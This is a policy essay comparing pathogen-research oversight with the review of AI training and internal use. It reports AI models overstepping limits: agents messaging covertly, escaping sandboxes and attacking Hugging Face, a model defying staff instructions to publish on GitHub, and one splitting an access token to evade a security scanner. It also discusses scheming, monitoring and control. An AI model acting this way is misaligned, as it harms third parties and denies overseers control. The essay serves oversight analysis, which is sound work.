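Narrow lists explain part of the Boston and mpox cases. NSABB, the government's biosecurity advisory board, studied both sets of rules and discussed a draft report in January 2023. In the draft, NSABB (2023) found that the DURC policies seemed to have achieved their original purpose, but only for a small fraction of life sciences research, and that a list adapts less easily than other approaches. It recommended review whenever work on any human, animal or plant pathogen was reasonably anticipated to have one of the seven effects. The board made changes after the January discussion, and NIH's *Statement on the Final Report of the National Science Advisory Board* (2023) announced the final version in March.

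In the survey by Gillum and colleagues, 52 per cent of academic respondents said their workplace already reviewed experiments the DURC policy didn't cover, compared with 28 per cent of those in commercial organisations.

Keeping a list up to date is hard. The government added the SARS hybrids to the select agent list only after an official at a research institution volunteered that such an experiment was planned. It left SARS-CoV-2 itself off the list during the pandemic because listing it would have required hospitals and laboratories to report every positive sample. The law allowed exemptions for at most 60 days.

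P3CO avoided this problem by using a definition, but the advisory board found that too narrow as well. The definition covered only pathogens that were both highly transmissible and highly virulent, so reviewers might overlook one that was extremely transmissible but only moderately virulent. The EcoHealth project exposed another difficulty, which is that scientists may have no evidence yet that a newly discovered virus can infect people, and the purpose of their research may be to find out.

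A second kind of failure comes from letting researchers and their institutions judge their own work. Scientists know their experiments best but also have the most to lose from a delay. P3CO made the opposite mistake and gave them hardly any role. The advisory board wanted scientists and institutions to identify risky projects, with federal officials checking them. Many institutions may not have enough staff to do this. Academic respondents in the survey rated financial support at 2.13 out of 5 for DURC oversight, 1.83 for P3CO oversight and 2.87 for the select agent programme, which is a legal requirement.

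Funding agencies had a conflict of interest too. Under P3CO, the expert group could review only the projects a funding agency sent it, and the agency made the final decision. GAO did not fault the framework's independence, because NIH had set up separate committees to identify projects for referral. But nobody outside the agency could demand a review, and HHS kept the group's membership secret, so GAO could not judge whether the members had the right expertise. HHS officials said staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in gain-of-function research. That is a serious reason to withhold members' names, but it does not justify withholding their qualifications.

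The 2026 policy responds to this criticism with its independent review body. ASPR says a federally funded research and development center, an outside organisation that does research for the government, will administer the body to keep it independent. Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH director, wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that agencies would no longer be marking their own homework. That is only partly true, because agencies still decide which proposals to send to the body and whether to follow its advice.

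Privately funded research mostly escaped review because the policies depended on federal funding. White House officials could not tell GAO how much research on enhanced pathogens was privately funded. Unless a private laboratory works with select agents, HHS may not know it exists. In 2016 the advisory board recommended covering all such research, and it repeated the recommendation in 2023. One written comment to NSABB (2023) argued for a binding law without exceptions, because a single unreviewed project could cause an unacceptable disaster even if 90 per cent of projects were reviewed.

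Vague terms made all these problems worse. One expert told GAO that "reasonably anticipated" could mean a dangerous result was more likely than not, but that others might take it to mean the result was certain. NIH officials said the criteria were well defined. Yet NIAID had written its own guidance, which told staff to refer projects when in doubt. GAO recommended a common standard, and in December 2025 it still listed that recommendation as unimplemented.

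The 2024 policy did define the phrase, but other problems remained. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) describes a two-day workshop where 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers discussed that policy. Participants supported its aims but found the text repetitive and unclear, and they expected institutions to apply the same rules differently. One said that the people responsible for the policy "literally don't know how to apply this". Participants also had no federal guidance on what an inspection would involve or what a risk mitigation plan should contain.

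The last kind of failure is overreach, which virologists were already worried about in 2023, when the advisory board proposed wider rules. Zimmer and Mueller (2023) reported that 150 virologists had warned against needless burdens on research, and that Seema Lakdawala of Emory University feared the rules would interfere with tracking bird flu. *Oversight of Pathogen Research Must Be Carefully Calibrated and Clearly Defined*, a reply to the board's recommendations, predicted "abundant unnecessary review" unless the rules stated clearly which experiments needed it. In NSABB's *Meeting Minutes* (2023), Jeremy Kamil of Louisiana State University argued that the largest new viral threats come from nature, so delaying surveillance or new antiviral drugs is also risky.

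The tuberculosis suspensions suggest that these warnings were partly right. They also show why it is hard to fix one problem without causing another. A short list is clear but leaves out dangerous work. A broad description of dangerous outcomes covers that work, but it also covers a lot of harmless research and relies more on the judgement of reviewers who may be short of time.

### Reactions to the 2026 ban

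The July 2026 policy uses a broad description, and the penalties for getting it wrong are severe. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford University, has long wanted stricter controls on risky pathogen research. He nevertheless told *Science*, in a passage that SEJ reprints, that the ways officials might carry out the policy range "from too permissive to too restrictive". He has good grounds for saying so, because the policy doesn't define "substantial" risk. One official could approve almost anything with a mitigation plan, while another could ban an experiment because a bad result was conceivable.

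Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, believes the government intends to "put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious diseases. Her claim about intentions is hard to test. Her more practical objection is that scientists often can't predict what an experiment will produce, which is why they run it. Under the policy, they are expected to judge this in advance and can be punished for a mistake, so a cautious scientist might choose another subject.

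The American Society for Microbiology said the banned categories were broad enough to impede the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather invest in safer facilities and training. The government answers that the policy does not ban the development of essential medical products, and that some experiments are not worth their risks under any circumstances. Supporters outside government include Vangie Dennis, a nurse and consultant, who said the decision emphasized reducing risk while maintaining support for science. She is quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026).

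In the same article Brenna Doran, an infection prevention consultant, asked what gap another oversight committee would fill. The P3CO record suggests that the gap was the lack of anyone outside the funding agency who could ensure that a risky project was reviewed. The new body can at least audit a sample of scientists' declarations that their work is not covered. This supports independent review, but it does not settle whether a ban is also needed, because P3CO's reviewers had already turned down dangerous experiments without one.

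How much society would lose from a ban depends on how useful the research is, and experts disagree about that. Seven of the eight experts whom GAO interviewed for its 2026 report said that gain-of-function research of concern had advanced scientific knowledge. The eight split evenly on whether it had helped to produce vaccines and treatments. One of the sceptics pointed out that companies develop vaccines against threats found in nature, and that a dangerous mutation made in a laboratory may never appear there.

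### Accidents that did not happen

These reviews were all meant to prevent a catastrophe, and there is no direct way to tell whether they did. In the literature it examined for its 2026 report, GAO found no illness or outbreak that had definitely resulted from this kind of research. Most of the experts it interviewed didn't identify one either. But one expert considered it proven beyond reasonable doubt that such research had caused the COVID-19 pandemic, and another thought a laboratory accident was possible. If the first expert is right, oversight failed to prevent a catastrophe. If the research has never caused an outbreak, that could be due to the reviews, good laboratory practice or luck.

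A clean record proves little about whether a review worked. Suppose that 20 risky projects each have a one-in-1,000 chance of starting an outbreak. The chance that at least one does is about 2 per cent. If a review halves the risk of every project, the chance falls to about 1 per cent. That could be a very valuable improvement, given how many people a pandemic can kill. But an outbreak is very unlikely in both cases, so a decade without one could not show whether the review had worked.

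The drawbacks of the reviews are just as hard to see. Nobody knows what the suspended tuberculosis projects would have found, or how many scientists decided not to propose an experiment because they expected trouble. Some of those experiments would have been dangerous and others useful.

Agencies could still publish much better evidence than they do now, including how many proposals they screened, how many they referred, how often researchers removed a risky experiment and how often work stopped because of an unexpected result. These figures would show whether risky projects were reaching the reviewers, though not how many accidents the reviews had prevented. In its 2026 report, GAO recommended that HHS regularly publish the outcomes of its risk reviews, the steps taken to reduce risk and the number of higher-risk projects it supports. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed.

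## What can go wrong while a model is still being trained and tested?

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, and OpenAI halted parts of its training and testing several times over the next few months. The case for reviewing AI training can therefore draw on an actual accident. The case for reviewing gain-of-function research rests mainly on possible accidents, because GAO found no outbreak that had definitely come from that research. The other main danger before staff begin ordinary use of a model is theft of its weights.

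### Stolen weights

A thief could steal the model's weights and run it, or steal the developer's methods, which METR calls "algorithmic secrets", and use them to build another model. Tests before public release do little to prevent either theft, because there is already something worth stealing during training.

Switching off a service ends the misuse that went through it, but halting a training run doesn't remove the risk, because the weights are still on the company's computers. METR points out that possessing them is risky even if nobody trains or runs the model again. Deleting every copy would remove the risk, but a developer that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model has a strong reason to keep it. Deletion also doesn't help once the weights have been stolen, because the thief can make more copies that nobody can recall.

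A stolen model is also more dangerous than the same model offered as a service. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the protections for Astra, a model the company was about to release. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful hacking requests and added outside protections, such as automated filters that look for misuse and stricter limits on accounts that seem risky. A thief who runs the weights on other computers avoids the filters and account limits. A model stolen early in training may also not have learned to refuse. When OpenAI tested its models with attempts to trick them into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. OpenAI credits new training techniques for the improvement, so a copy stolen before that training would lack it.

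METR wants developers to secure their existing weights before they build more powerful models. A government security review is therefore most useful before the training that makes the weights valuable. METR also wants developers to tell the public more about unreleased models, though it admits that secrecy gives some protection against theft.

### How OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face

Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, compiled a chronology of the 2026 break-in from public information. In May, models that OpenAI was training gained access to the internet without permission. OpenAI had also put AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own using software tools, in separate sandboxes to work on unrelated tasks. From 12 May, these agents were leaving each other messages on an improvised message board. A team at the company noticed the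 messages that month, but nobody understood their significance.

On 27 June, staff investigating suspicious activity linked it to an evaluation of the models' hacking skills, but advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation. On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the agents' message board, and resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July. The agents found another way to communicate within three days of losing the board, and got back onto the internet.

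Over a weekend that month, around 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In more than 17,000 actions, they ran code on the company's working servers, stole internal credentials and copied several private code repositories. They also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The models were running with reduced safeguards so that the evaluation could measure their full hacking ability.

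OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI made its own announcement on 21 July, ten weeks after the first messages between agents. The company had automated monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running them on these evaluations. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on its coding agents and its biggest reinforcement learning runs, which staff considered riskier.

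After the incident, OpenAI halted all work in its research clusters where a frontier model could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon allowed code to run again in a more restricted way, then decided job by job what could resume.

The harm came from a test meant to measure danger, so METR's advice to test models earlier carries a risk. A law requiring early hacking tests could make an accident more likely unless it also required good containment. A review at public release would probably have missed the problem. OpenAI's later tests suggest that the safeguards on its public service would have prevented the attack. If so, a reviewer who examined only the public version would have seen protections that the test version lacked.

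Not For Private Gain argues that the attack was foreseeable and avoidable. The warnings must look clearer now than they did then, but the decision to resume on 7 July is hard to defend because the agents had just crashed a server, and staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation ten days earlier. A rule requiring outside approval to restart would have applied to that decision.

### Astra and the August pause

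On 7 August OpenAI announced that another model might be dangerous, this time before it had done any known harm. Its staff had spent the previous few days evaluating Astra, which was still in development and had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous abilities. A model can meet that threshold in either of two ways:

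- it finds previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, and develops working ways to exploit them, without human help;
- it devises and carries out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a broad goal.

OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and strengthened protection of the model's weights. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public example of a leading developer slowing work on a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

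OpenAI had set the threshold for a Critical model years in advance. Not For Private Gain points out that the framework named no safeguards for such a model because OpenAI had intended to update the framework before one existed. The company therefore had to work out the safeguards when it already had the model.

On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its research systems and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while staff did smaller ones to see how the models behaved. On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large run, which was for future versions of Astra. Four days later it confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold.

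Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic responded that its own safeguards prevent the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. This claim is hard to accept in full, because models from Anthropic and Meta have also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Not For Private Gain attributes those cases to models accidentally left outside a sandbox. A well-behaved model would do less harm after such a mistake, but good behaviour evidently did not prevent the unauthorised access in these cases.

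OpenAI's new monitoring system checks models' internal activity as they produce each piece of text and passes anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting such activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are supposed to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power the monitored models use.

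### The stop that failed in September

The next incident did almost no damage. On 20 September, an OpenAI research model was trying to work out who had written a blog post from a set of clues. Its training sandbox should have kept it off the live internet, but it contacted a public chatbot and asked for help. Most of the answers were useless, and the model eventually told its user that it could not identify the author. *What Would It Take to Restart?* (Zinner, 2026) reconstructs the episode from OpenAI's incident report.

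OpenAI's monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it continued. Staff were confused about whether it should have stopped, and someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. In August, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had written that it was working towards automatic shutdown for severe problems and clearer rules about who could stop or restart a run.

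OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and other work in which its most capable models used tools. The pause was still in force when Zinner wrote on 28 September, and a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), covered it the next day. OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model involved. The model had behaved this way even though the scoring system in its training correctly penalised the behaviour.

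Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, regards containment failures as ordinary engineering problems, to be handled by finding the cause, fixing it and improving the process. There is some evidence for this view. In July OpenAI learned of a major attack from the victim, while in September its own monitoring caught a minor breach within minutes. But OpenAI had known since at least August that it needed a reliable automatic stop, and it kept training its models without one. Zinner objects that under Huang's approach the developer still decides when the problem is fixed.

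### What a review of a training run would examine

On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI published its guidelines on safety cases for training. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that developers explain why a system is safe enough to develop, and it counted training and fine-tuning as development. AISI, the British government's AI safety body, also applies the term to both training and deployment. Other industries have mostly used safety cases for finished systems, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) also ties safety cases to deployment. A case for training is harder to write because the model keeps changing after reviewers have approved it.

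The contents of OpenAI's guidelines appear in a Chinese news report by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. A safety case would cover alignment, containment and monitoring.

For alignment, the developer would show how it keeps training from rewarding bad behaviour. Staff and automated tools would check the training data, adjust the programs that score the model's work, and fix tasks that a model could pass by cheating. They would also track whether the model recognises when it is being tested and behaves differently, which would make other test results less reliable.

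Containment covers the sandbox and the computers it runs on. The developer would use several layers of protection and keep trying to break through them to find and fix weaknesses. It would also keep tamper-proof records of what its models do in training, evaluation and internal use, so that investigators could reconstruct an incident even if a model had gained control of part of the system.

The monitoring would have to catch known kinds of misbehaviour reliably, even if that meant some false alarms. Each high-priority alert would have a deadline, and if nobody acknowledged it in time, the affected training would pause automatically. The automatic pause alone would not have solved the problem in September, when a person responded within minutes but the run continued.

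Once the training team had written its safety case, someone from another team would write a dissenting report that identified flaws in it and gave an independent estimate of the risk. The training team would have to reply. The case would then go to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom could veto the run. The leaders in charge of the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. The company would also have a plan ready for pausing all affected runs if someone later found a problem that undermined the case, such as a new security vulnerability.

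The guidelines also cover harm that can outlast a training run. Developers use some models to produce training data for other models or to score their work. If such a model turns out to be misaligned, its faults may have spread to those other models. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI wants to be able to trace every such use so that staff can remove the effects.

Before training, a case of this kind can show that the sandbox has withstood determined attacks, that monitors cover every part of the work, and that a stop order actually stops a run, but not what the model will be able to do after training. AISI considered ability tests sufficient for earlier models because those models could not cause certain kinds of severe harm. That argument doesn't apply to a model that is about to gain new abilities in training, and Astra shows that such abilities can be dangerous.

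The alignment part of the case is the weakest at this stage. Reviewers can check that the scoring penalises bad behaviour, but the September model misbehaved even though its scoring was correct. OpenAI's smaller trial runs in August were a sensible way to get better evidence, but a larger run may still produce a model that behaves differently.

### Reviewing a run without a forecast

Critics of training-stage review can fairly object that most runs are harmless and that nobody can reliably tell in advance which ones are not. Reviewers of pathogen research faced the same difficulty when they had to decide what an experiment was "reasonably anticipated" to produce. OpenAI knew more about Astra than any government did, and its own framework was still not ready when the test results came in. A regulator that tried to forecast every new model's abilities would make many mistakes and could hold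 up a lot of useful work, as NIH did with tuberculosis research. Even without an outside reviewer, OpenAI reports "great cost and delays" from its new security measures.

But a reviewer can judge containment and security without predicting how capable the next model will be. In July the monitors were not running on the evaluations that went wrong. In September, according to Zinner, a detector that might have caught the breach had been set to ignore the part of the system where it happened, and the automatic stop did not work. An inspector could have found the gaps in monitoring by comparing a list of running jobs with a list of monitored ones, and could have tested the stop with a drill. A reviewer can also ask who has access to the model's weights and whether anyone could copy them unnoticed.

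This reply still requires some judgement about ability. A sandbox that holds one model may not hold a more capable one, and the agents in the July incident got out through a previously unknown flaw that no inspection could have listed. A reviewer can allow for this by assuming that the new model will be at least as good at hacking as the best existing one, and then asking what would happen if one layer of protection failed. OpenAI takes a similar shortcut. Its monitoring rules cover reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, so it only has to compare a new model with one it already has.

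Review can also recur during a training run. OpenAI's guidelines apply before a developer starts or continues frontier reinforcement learning, so reviewers could test the partly trained model and tighten the conditions if it had become more dangerous than expected. To avoid burdening harmless runs, they could approve a set of safeguards once for many runs, until a new weakness or a much more capable model made the approval out of date. This approval would cover the model only inside its sandbox. Using the model for ordinary work would need a different safety argument, because staff deliberately give it access to the company's code and internal systems.

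## What can go wrong when only the developer's staff use a model?

Once staff use a model for ordinary work outside its sandbox, it can misuse any access they give it, sometimes months before customers see the model.

### Why staff use differs from public use

Staff may have a version of the model that refuses nothing and is connected to the systems that train the developer's next model. Customers get a version that refuses some requests and can work only with the files and accounts they connect to it.

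*AI Behind Closed Doors*, a paper by Stix and colleagues for Apollo Research, gives two reasons to expect weaker safeguards on models used only inside a company. Safeguards often make a model less capable, so researchers have a reason to work without them. The company also gains fewer customers and less reputation from safety when nobody outside can use the model.

Wide permissions also make mistakes harder to catch. In 2025, engineers usually reviewed the code that models wrote, but Stix and colleagues expected that models would soon write code faster than people could check it.

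Outsiders are also less likely to learn of misbehavior when only staff use a model. Customers, journalists and competitors may notice when a public model misbehaves, but misbehavior inside a company may be visible only to employees and automated monitors. The company then decides what to tell anyone else, apart from what a few recent laws require it to report.

### What METR and Apollo Research warned about

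In January 2025 METR argued that employees might misuse a powerful model for ideological or practical reasons, and that the public would not want a few people deciding in secret how to use it. A test before release cannot prevent misuse that has already happened. Stix and colleagues mention a longer-lasting version, in which an employee tampers with the next model's training data so that the model, and those it helps to build, stay loyal to that employee. Neither source describes a real case, so this is a forecast, but it requires only a dishonest employee and a capable model that doesn't refuse.

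Stix and colleagues also argue that internal use could go wrong if training gives a model a goal its developer did not intend and the model hides this goal during tests. They call such a model "scheming". The developer, seeing nothing wrong, might use it for AI research and perhaps for safety research. The model would then have access to computing power, code and the systems meant to watch it, and it could influence how the company trains its successor. According to METR, it might use that access to sabotage research, copy its own weights to outside computers and persuade or coerce people to help it, among other things. Staff have since seen models break out of their restrictions, but a hidden plan of this kind is still a prediction.

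Stix and colleagues also worried about AI research that speeds itself up. If a model can do part of the work of researchers, who are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable staff, the company improves its models faster, and the improved models can do more of the work. A leading company can then extend its lead. It also has a reason to keep its best model to itself, because competitors can't learn from a model they can't use. Outsiders, who judge progress by the models they can try, would notice the change late. Some companies have held capable models back for a while. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as good as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's release.

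If AI sped up one company's research far beyond everyone else's, that company could gain great economic and political influence before governments understood what had happened. Stix and colleagues think this could disrupt democratic institutions, gradually or abruptly. METR argues more modestly that the public has a right to know about very capable models so that it can prepare or object. There is now good evidence that AI speeds up AI research, but a takeover of political power is still a forecast.

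### The model that kept trying

In July 2026 OpenAI described how a new model behaved when some of the company's staff used it. The model was built to work on its own for very long periods, and it had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often looked for a way around it.

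In one case, staff asked the model to work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a significant improvement. Staff had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's instructions. Its sandbox was supposed to block outside access, so it spent an hour finding a flaw in it and then published its work.

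OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one from Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model that another company was testing on the same contest. The leak did little harm because it concerned a way to train small models faster. But OpenAI could not take the method back, and the same behaviour could have exposed something far more sensitive.

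In another case, the model found that other systems had solved the problem it was working on and tried to extract their private solutions from the server that scored them. A security scanner detected an access token, a string of characters that works like a password, and blocked the attempt. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them only when its program ran, so the scanner never received the whole token.

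OpenAI paused access to the model. Its pre-deployment tests had missed these kinds of behaviour, partly because tests designed for models that run briefly may not show what a model does after hours of failed attempts. The company wrote new tests based on the failures and trained the model to retain its instructions during long tasks. It also built a monitor that examines whole sequences of actions, since each step may look harmless on its own, and can pause the work.

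OpenAI tested the changes by replaying a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be minor. One of the missed cases was a command that would have shut down every program the model was allowed to stop on that machine if it had not timed out. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported on 20 July that it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since. That claim covers only staff use of this model. On 21 July, OpenAI announced the attack on Hugging Face, which had started in an evaluation.

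The episode supports METR's claim that a model can cause harm before release. But if a law had required the model to pass OpenAI's existing tests before staff could use it, the model would have passed. Although a regulator could demand better tests, OpenAI learned what to test for only after watching the model fail. Requiring approval before staff use would therefore have helped little unless the approval also limited the model's access at first and could be withdrawn later.

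These failures are weaker evidence of scheming. The model wrote, both to its user and in its reasoning, that it was bypassing the scanner, and it broke the rules to finish a task that people had given it. A model with a secret goal would have good reason to hide its actions and might be much harder for OpenAI's monitor to catch.

### How much AI research AI now does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company delegates a growing share of AI development to its models, though no model can yet design and build its own successor without people. In one experiment, Anthropic compared Claude's choice of what to try next with the human researcher's at difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude matched the researcher's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent by April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

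In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader estimate in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes tracking how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. By the first measure, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, put "leads" in quotation marks, which is fair because people still supervised the work. The figure comes from ratings by Anthropic's own models, so Claude was in effect assessing its own work, and the ratings may have been too generous or too strict. The increase is more informative than the level, provided the raters applied the same standard in both months.

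The share of work that AI leads also differs from how much AI speeds up the work. If Claude's 26 per cent took no time and everything else took as long as before, the whole would take 74 per cent of the original time, making research about 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be lower, because Claude's share does take some time, or higher, because Claude also helps with the work that people lead.

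Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 said that AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic was less certain in the private version, and readers of the public one could not have known how close the estimate was to a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was a speedup of just under two times, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of the company's own indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

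METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought was too small and too crudely worded to reveal much about the risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August report, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

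### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time on the assessment between 12 August and 29 October. It interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment from Anthropic but used the company's models for free.

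METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have clear right answers. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 times or 3 times the earlier rate.

The main public evidence is an index that combines a model's scores on many tests. Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said the difference could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

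METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. Other factors probably contributed to the faster progress in late 2025. Models could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on their own, but researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life".

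Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. It said it did so because the information could speed up other AI developers. That concern is reasonable, because publishing a method for faster AI research would spread what METR is worried about. METR was still free to say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it.

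Even so, the assessment gave outsiders information they could not have got from public models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that ability had jumped once and the pace had otherwise not changed. That argument fails once the unreleased models are included. As Stix and colleagues had predicted, progress sped up where the public couldn't see it.

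Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. The company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, but based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

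Cotra also estimates how much AI must be helping each researcher. A model's abilities depend on training compute and on the quality of the methods. Compute has not been growing faster than before, so the methods must have been improving more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. Allowing for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it, she uses a range of two to three times. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour:

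$$\text{rate of discovery} \propto \sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{experiment compute}}$$

Making research two to three times as fast with the same computing power would take four to nine times as much labour. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research moves faster, so Cotra raises her estimate to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve, but METR's criticism of the earlier staff survey is a reason not to rely on that agreement.

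Cotra writes that if this acceleration keeps feeding on itself, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. The weakest point of this forecast is the assumption that nothing will slow the acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Test scores may also be a poor guide to how well AI does research, where the right answer is often unclear.

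Faster progress would be a problem for oversight even if a government doubts the forecast. If the pace doubled, a quarterly report would cover as much progress as a six-monthly report did before.

### From the 2025 questionnaire to outside testers

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked AI companies how they managed internal use. Its table of answers has columns for OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. One company had no formal risk management requirements for internal use, while another required the same effort as for public release. One had finished its outside safety tests only after staff were already using the model widely.

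The companies could also tick safeguards from a list. Two limited access to helpful-only models to staff with a legitimate research need, and one of them also kept records of all internal use for at least 30 days. None ticked the option of analysing all internal use for abnormal activity, although one replied that its safeguards depended on the product and the type of harm. OpenAI referred to its Preparedness Framework and replied that it had no model at the Critical level.

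By late 2026 OpenAI did have one, Astra, and it was monitoring all internal use of its frontier models. Outsiders had also begun to test these defences. METR says one of its employees spent three weeks in March attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. Later, an employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI, did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its working systems, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified this.

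Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their internal models and read the models' reasoning for its first Frontier Risk Report, and Anthropic has since brought in outside evaluators. This is a big improvement on 2025. But it depends on companies volunteering, and METR's list of its work includes no such testing at xAI or Z.ai.

Models used only by a developer's staff can still do things nobody asked for. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic has confirmed that Claude bypassed a paywall to collect vote counts from the US state of Georgia during an internal statistics project. The company says Claude saw only totals, not individual voters' records.

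### The case for leaving staff use alone

AI companies do research by trying out unfinished models, and safety researchers need to try them too. OpenAI could build its new monitor and tests only because staff had used the long-running model and seen it fail. Stix and colleagues commend OpenAI for using an early version of its Voice Engine speech model internally to study safety. They also quote Google DeepMind's expectation that AI will come to do most of the intellectual work in AI safety. If a regulator kept new models from safety staff for months, as NIH did with tuberculosis projects, those researchers would have to study old models instead of the dangerous new ones.

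That is a good reason to avoid slow or indiscriminate review, but not to exempt staff use. Work on dangerous pathogens is research too, and METR points out that society expects strong security from the laboratories long before there is any product. Anthropic doesn't treat AI-led AI research as routine either. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, named it as his first concern when he called on the industry to slow down in September, according to Brinsa.

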